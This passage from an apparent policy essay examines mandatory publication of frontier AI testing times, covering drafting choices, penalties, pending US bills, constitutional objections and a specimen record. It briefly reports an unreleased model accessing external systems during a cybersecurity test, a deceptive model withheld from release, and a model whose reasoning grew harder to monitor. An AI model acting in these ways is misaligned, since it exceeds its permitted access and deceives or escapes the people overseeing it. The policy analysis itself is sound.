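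On this account, the developer stopped the release because of the test results, and public figures about testing time played no part. The newspaper's report also came after the decision. The case therefore supports a common argument against the disclosure rule, that a developer with serious internal standards will act on a bad result whether or not outsiders are tracking how long it tests.

Outside pressure may still have made OpenAI more cautious. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a cybersecurity test. In September the Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI therefore had good reason to expect that a deceptive model would cause it more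 trouble that autumn than a year earlier.

OpenAI may also have expected to publish the two bad results. It normally issues a system card with each major model, and a card showing that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor would have been awkward. If that influenced the decision, disclosure did help, but it was disclosure of the results rather than of how long the tests took.

OpenAI could probably tolerate the delay, too. It already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the announcement. A company whose best product was well behind its rivals' might have decided differently given the same results. OpenAI has since acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which suggests that the decision was not a one-off.

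This is a single case, and the explanation comes from the company that made the decision. It is good evidence that testing can change a release when managers are willing to act on it, but little evidence about what makes them willing. The proposed rule would not have covered the case, because it applies only to released models. The public would have seen how long OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, but not how long it took to find that GPT-6.1 Astra was unfit for release.

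### How publication could shorten testing

Publication could also shorten testing by showing developers how long their competitors test. Suppose a cautious developer tests for 30 days, partly because it believes that customers expect it. It then learns from the published records that its main rival, which has lost no business, tests for 8 days. The cautious developer's managers now know that the extra three weeks earn them less than they thought, and its sales team can cite the rival's figure when arguing for an earlier launch.

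Publishing testing times could lead developers to test less, much as publishing prices helped Danish concrete companies charge more. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing what individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping that buyers would look for better deals. Prices rose by 15–20% within a year. *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albæk, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) attributes the rise to sellers using the figures to avoid undercutting one another. A developer could cut its testing without any such collusion if it learned from the published times that it was unusually slow.

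How far this happens depends on what developers already know. They hire one another's staff and use some of the same evaluators, so they probably have a rough idea of how long their rivals test. Customers and legislators know much less. Publication would therefore reveal less to competitors than to outsiders, which reduces the danger, though company boards may take an official figure more seriously than a rumour.

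OpenAI has an interest in common rules for the same reason. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards. Such standards could protect a cautious developer from losing out to less cautious rivals, whereas a disclosure rule would only show the developer what its rivals do.

A modest norm could also become a ceiling, and South Korean auditing provides direct evidence on this. Shin and Jeong (2017), in *한국공인회계사회가 제공한 평균감사투입시간이 실제 감사시간 및 감사품질에 미치는 영향*, divided auditors' actual hours by the Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants' average for similar companies. From 2012 to 2015, the mean ratio fell every year towards 1, and the spread around it narrowed. According to Kim and Jeong's summary of the study, auditors above the average reduced their hours each year, while those below it showed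 no consistent trend.

The ratio also falls if the average rises, so a falling ratio does not prove that auditors worked less. An earlier study by Park and Cho, which Kim and Jeong also describe, found that audit hours grew more after the guideline appeared, especially at companies that had been below it. Both findings can be true if the guideline lengthened the shortest audits and shortened the longest ones.

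Shin and Jeong found the link between audit hours and quality mainly among auditors who worked fewer hours than average, so shortening the longest audits may have done little harm. Shortening AI testing might do more, because a developer that cut its testing to four weeks to match an industry average could miss dangers like those that took two months to find in GPT-4.

Once the Korean standard had legal backing, critics made the opposite complaint. A business official told Asia Business Daily that companies had to treat a figure meant as a reference as a minimum. Jeong Do-jin, a professor of business administration at Chung-Ang University, argued that guaranteeing a minimum removes the incentive to compete on quality. Whether a figure acts as a minimum or a maximum therefore seems to depend on the consequences of falling below it. The EU's figure of 20 business days is somewhere between the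 two Korean versions, since signatories have to justify testing for less time but get no credit for testing longer.

Readers could also take a long test as a bad sign. From 2014, Korean auditors had to disclose the hours that a second reviewer spent checking the main team's work. Lee and Hwang (2024), in *Investor response to engagement quality review hours*, found that share prices then responded less to surprises in quarterly earnings at companies with unusually long reviews. Investors evidently used the figure and trusted these companies' earnings less, presumably because they took a long review as a sign that the reviewers had found something to worry about.

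AI customers could easily reason the same way. A customer who saw only that SecureBio had spent longer testing GPT-6.2 Astra than GPT-5.5 might conclude that the newer model was riskier. A developer that feared this reaction would have a reason to end testing early, unless the record also included what the extra days had achieved.

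## Writing the rule: contents, deadline, exemptions and penalties

The easiest way to introduce a disclosure rule would be to add a testing record to the report that California already requires when a developer releases a frontier model. The drafter would still have to decide which models and tests the record must cover, who reads it and when, what developers may withhold, and what the penalties are for a missing or false record.

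### Which models and which tests

Capability is closer to what matters than computing power, but a rule based on it would invite more disputes like the one over GPT-4.1. The drafter should therefore use computing power, as SB 53 does, and require developers to report the figure to the regulator.

The rule could reasonably cover every developer above the computing threshold, whatever its size, because a testing record costs very little compared with training a frontier model. By contrast, a policy framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development, according to Quartz. California uses only revenue to decide who must summarise risk assessments, so a well-funded laboratory that gives its model away could escape that duty.

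Release should mean the first day on which people outside the company can use the model for their own purposes, whatever the company calls it. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, has the same exemption as SB 53 for access given to develop or evaluate a model. The drafter should limit this exemption to testers whom the developer has selected and who have agreed to test, so that a public "experiment" does not qualify. Developers may object that open trials find faults a small group would miss. They could still run such trials, but would have to publish how much testing they had done beforehand.

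Even a model that the developer calls a minor update should get a short record. The record might state only that the developer ran no new tests for biological risk and relied on results from March. SB 53 lets each developer decide what counts as a substantial modification, while the FRONTIER Act would have a regulator set the criteria. Developers would find the regulator's criteria harder to manipulate, but the choice of definition matters less if every release needs at least a short record.

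The drafter also has to decide which tests developers must disclose. Developers run automated evaluations throughout training, so a full record could have thousands of entries. But if developers could choose which tests to list, they could leave out those that went badly. A workable compromise is to require every evaluation that the developer cites in its safety report or that managers considered when approving the release. The developer should also list any evaluation that it started on the released checkpoint and abandoned, because readers may want to know why the developer stopped it.

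### Public, regulator or both

Disclosing the record only to a regulator would have some advantages. Officials could ask follow-up questions and would be less likely than journalists to mistake an efficient test for a careless one. Developers would not see their rivals' figures, so a cautious developer would not learn that it was testing for longer than it had to.

But the rule's effect would then depend on how many officials had time to read the records. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly expects government assessments before release to bind only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity" (CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre). Customers also could not act on figures they never see. If the records were public, journalists, campaigners and buyers could read them too, at no cost to the state.

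Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that removed material from its published report would have to send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. California only requires the developer to keep what it removed. Sending the full version automatically is better because the regulator can judge the redactions without first suspecting a problem.

The regulator should also keep the public records in one register with a fixed format. Researchers could then check the entries with software, as they did with overdue clinical trials, and a developer could not quietly replace its original entry.

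### When the record is due

The obvious deadline is the day of release, when developers already publish safety reports. Some supporters of transparency think tying requirements to releases is a mistake, for three reasons.

Tying the disclosure deadline to a model's release causes three problems. First, launches are complicated and usually rushed. If an unfinished document can delay a launch, managers will press staff to finish it on time however much quality suffers, and safety researchers will spend their time on paperwork. Second, most of the danger probably comes from models that a company uses internally, and a deadline tied to release encourages people to treat a model as harmless until the public gets it, even if they know better. Third, the rule never covers a model that the company doesn't release, which matters most when that model is far more capable than anything on sale.

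The alternative is for developers to report every quarter, or within about a month of each release. They would also report on an unreleased model if it was well ahead of their public ones and staff had used it for longer than a set period. They could delay publication by a few months to avoid revealing their plans. Under this scheme, a report may arrive after the danger it describes, and results for one model have to serve as evidence about the next. That is acceptable if progress is gradual and the safeguards have some margin. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, developers would have to report more often.

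The point about haste applies more to a risk assessment than to a testing record. An assessment takes judgement and possibly weeks of writing, whereas the dates, staff hours and checkpoint fingerprints exist as soon as the tests end, if the developer kept proper logs. Haste could still affect the record's comparison of an earlier checkpoint with the released one, because staff may need to run a benchmark on both in the busiest week of the project.

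Quarterly reports can also come too late. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, so a quarterly record of the older model's testing could have appeared after many customers had moved on. A month's delay would do less damage. The developer would know its figures were going to be published and could not change them by waiting, though it would avoid questions on launch day, when the most people are paying attention.

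The other two reasons are sound, and a deadline tied to release can't address them. A record due at release would have missed GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI tested and then shelved. These reasons justify adding a second duty rather than postponing the first. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A drafter could create the second duty by adding testing dates to that summary.

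The rule should probably require developers to disclose the dates, durations and checkpoints on release day, and allow 30 days for comparisons between checkpoints and for final staff hours from outside testers. Developers would send records for internal models to the regulator each quarter.

### What developers may withhold

Industry groups have objected to federal disclosure duties on confidentiality grounds. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, who warned that a bill's audits and data-sharing rules "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". That worry is reasonable when an auditor has access to a company's files, but much less convincing when applied to the date of a finished test.

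Once a model is out, rivals can no longer use its testing dates to predict its launch. They could learn from several records that a company usually releases a model, for example, nine days after fixing the final checkpoint, but to predict the next launch they would still need to know when the company had fixed its next checkpoint, which it would not yet have published. Computing time is more revealing because it suggests how much hardware a company can spare, so the rule could let developers report it as a range.

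The industry's own guidance supports publishing most of this information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which draws on discussions among the forum's member developers, sorts information from biological evaluations into public, shared within trusted networks, and private. The identity of the tested model is normally public. Details of how evaluators enhanced a model's performance belong in trusted networks, but the guidance says it may be appropriate to publish the number of hours they spent on this.

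The same guidance would keep a specific vulnerability private until the developer has fixed it or a set time, such as 12 months, has passed. A disclosure rule could adopt that exemption for any entry that would lead attackers to an unfixed vulnerability. The exemption should expire so that a developer cannot use it to hide an embarrassing entry permanently.

The FRONTIER Act includes another useful exemption. If a developer supplies a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it can postpone the public report until it offers the model more widely, as long as the Under Secretary gets the report at once.

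A developer that withholds information on any grounds should mark the field as withheld and give the reason. Anthropic's 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require developers to identify and justify "any redactions or omissions". Covering omissions improves on SB 53, which doesn't treat a date as redacted if the developer never wrote it down.

### Explaining a short test

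In South Korea, audits grew much longer once the benchmark for audit hours carried consequences. A mild version for AI would adopt the EU's figure of 20 business days as the benchmark and require any developer that tested for less time to explain why. Readers without technical training could then compare a developer's testing time with the benchmark, and a developer with a good reason for a short test could give it in the disclosure.

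Developers might all copy the same vague sentence about "mature testing methods", so the rule should require at least one fact that someone can check, such as the dates on which the same test suite ran on an earlier checkpoint. The benchmark should apply only to work that depends on people, such as expert red-teaming.

A 20-day benchmark could also lead a developer that now tests for 30 days to stop at 20. To discourage this, the rule could require every developer to state why it stopped, however long it tested. The number of days does not show whether a developer had finished its planned tests or stopped because the launch date had arrived.

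Martino Lena has a broader proposal for such decisions. The EU's AI Office would maintain a public list, or taxonomy, of the points in a model's life where developers make choices that science alone cannot settle. The list could follow the stages in the Code of Practice, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release. Developers would place each decision in the taxonomy and state the principles behind it, but could decide as they liked. The AI Office could then see which companies were consistent outliers and question their choices.

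The taxonomy would capture things that a testing record cannot. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but released it anyway because the company considered the model's underlying alignment the main safeguard. That decision may matter more than another week of testing.

A stated principle is much harder to verify than a date, though. The AI Office would also have to write the taxonomy, keep it up to date and review many statements carefully worded by companies' lawyers. A disclosure rule could start with the decision about when to stop testing, and require developers to give their reason for it alongside the dates.

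### Penalties for missing and false records

The rule should penalize developers for missing or false records, never for short tests. If a developer could be liable for disclosing a two-day test, it would have a strong reason to report ten days, and the rule would in effect set an unstated minimum testing period.

A developer might withhold a record to avoid the reaction to it. In the invented example from the first section, news of a short test cost the developer $6 million in cancelled contracts. Under SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation, withholding the record would be cheaper. The FRONTIER Act has the same maximum but treats each day of a continuing violation as a new one, so the fines could exceed $6 million from the seventh day. If the developer saw only a one-in-ten chance of a fine, the expected penalty would take 60 days to reach $6 million, but a missing record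 is easy to notice.

Anthropic's 2025 proposal includes a 30-day "right to cure", which presumably means that a developer could correct a violation within that time and avoid a penalty. This is fair for honest errors, such as swapping a day and a month, and should be limited to them. If it also covered missing records, it would in effect extend the deadline without penalty. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after release, which is within the 30 days.

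A false record is harder to detect than a missing one, so the penalty for falsifying records has to be larger to deter companies equally. A fixed fine that would ruin a start-up would barely affect the largest companies, which is why the EU uses a percentage of turnover. According to Quartz, Anthropic's 2026 framework also links penalties to global revenue and increases them for repeated violations.

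The FRONTIER Act would forbid developers to knowingly "convey a false impression" about any subject that the report must cover, unless they acted reasonably and in good faith. This could apply to a developer that made its testing period look longer by counting a single early question, but only if the report had to cover testing times.

### What Congress and Anthropic have proposed

The version of the bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026 requires a transparency report, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The report must include the model's release date and information about each assessment of catastrophic risk, including the results and the extent of third-party involvement. The bill does not mention when the assessments took place, how long they lasted or which checkpoint they concerned.

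The FRONTIER Act allows the Under Secretary to set "approaches, formats, and procedures" for these reports. The Under Secretary could issue a template with spaces for testing dates, since the dates are plainly information about an assessment. A developer could object that the power covers the form of a report and not its contents. Adding "including the dates, duration and model version tested" to the bill would settle the dispute.

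The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed assessor to judge their safety practices. The assessor would report at least every six months and state the "time period covered", meaning the period the assessor reviewed, not how long the developer spent on its own tests.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and there are now two rival bills. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. An agency that grants approvals would have good reason to ask how long testing took, but the bill would need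 a separate provision to require anyone to publish the answer.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes plans for safety frameworks, incident reporting and "increased transparency", but does not mention testing times. Representative Don Beyer, one of the sponsors, invited further comments on the outline, so this is the easiest of the three bills to influence.

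Anthropic's 2025 framework would have developers summarise their "testing and evaluation procedures" at release, but it wouldn't require dates or durations. According to Quartz, the company's 2026 framework would require developers to publish summaries of their test results and have at least one independent evaluator review them. Quartz mentions no requirement to disclose how long the tests took.

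In October 2026, Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would require evaluators who found an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Someone would have to record the end date to know when the 72 hours began, so publishing it would take little extra work. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

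A duty to publish testing times may have a fair chance of becoming law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state, European and company proposals, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while more modest ones that reflected industry practice had passed. Legislators added a requirement for a third-party evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. Publishing three facts would burden a developer much less than an outside evaluation. However, New York dropped its requirement to keep detailed test records, even though that was also modest.

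### The compelled-speech objection

A US rule would probably face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment, which companies can invoke, limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, flagged the "Free Expression implications" of an earlier AI bill by Obernolte and Trahan as a subject for later work.

A developer could argue that the rule forces it to publish a figure that readers will take as an admission of carelessness, even though a short test can be a good one. Two 2024 decisions by the federal appeals court that covers California give this argument some support. The court ruled against a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech, because it thought the law made companies take a position on controversial questions. It also ruled against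 a duty to write reports on the risk that online services would expose children to harmful content. Those reports went to the state in confidence, so sending a testing record only to a regulator would not necessarily protect the rule from this challenge.

The main reply relies on *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision that allowed Ohio to require lawyers who advertised "no recovery, no fee" arrangements to mention that clients might still owe court costs. Under that decision, the government can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it sells, if the duty is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not too burdensome. Test dates are facts about a product, and a developer can publish them without expressing an opinion.

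This reply is persuasive for dates but does not guarantee success. A court might decide that a safety report is not commercial speech, in which case the lenient test might not apply. A factual statement can also carry a judgement. In 2014 another federal appeals court struck down a requirement that companies state that certain products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a phrase about minerals that fund armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When the court reheard the case in 2015, it objected that the phrase made companies confess to moral responsibility for the war.

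The drafter can reduce the risk by avoiding labels such as "inadequately tested" and letting developers add their own comments. The duty to explain a short test is easier to challenge in court than the duty to publish dates, because an explanation involves opinion. A US version of Martino Lena's taxonomy would be even easier to challenge, since its purpose is to make companies set out their value judgements. The drafter should put the three facts and the explanation in separate clauses, and state that the clause on the facts remains in force if a court strikes down the one on the explanation.

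### A specimen record

The record below uses the 28-day example, with day 1 on Monday 5 April 2027. The working days, staff hours and computing time come from that example, and the other details are invented. The first part covers the model as a whole.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Released checkpoint | C9, fixed on 3 May 2027, with its 64-character hash |
| Release decision | 11 May 2027 |
| First use by outsiders | 12 May 2027 |
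| Fields withheld | None |
| Due by 11 June 2027 | Comparison of C5 with C9 on the same benchmarks |

The second part has a column for each evaluation.

| Field | Internal expert tests | Automated suite | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | C5, fixed on 2 April | C9 | C9 |
| Configuration | No refusal training; classifiers off | Same as released model | Classifiers off |
| First and last day | 5–30 April | 4–5 May | 4–10 May |
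| Working days | 20 | 2 | 5 |
| Staff hours | 640, developer's staff | 16, developer's staff | 120, outside staff |
| Chip hours | Not required | 24,000 on a named chip | Not required |
| Working days from last result to decision | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Reason for stopping | Testers had finished the planned work | All runs had finished | Release decision was due the next day; testers had not started two planned tests |
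| Explanation if under 20 business days | Not needed | Not needed for automated tests | C9 did not exist until 3 May, and the developer kept its launch date |
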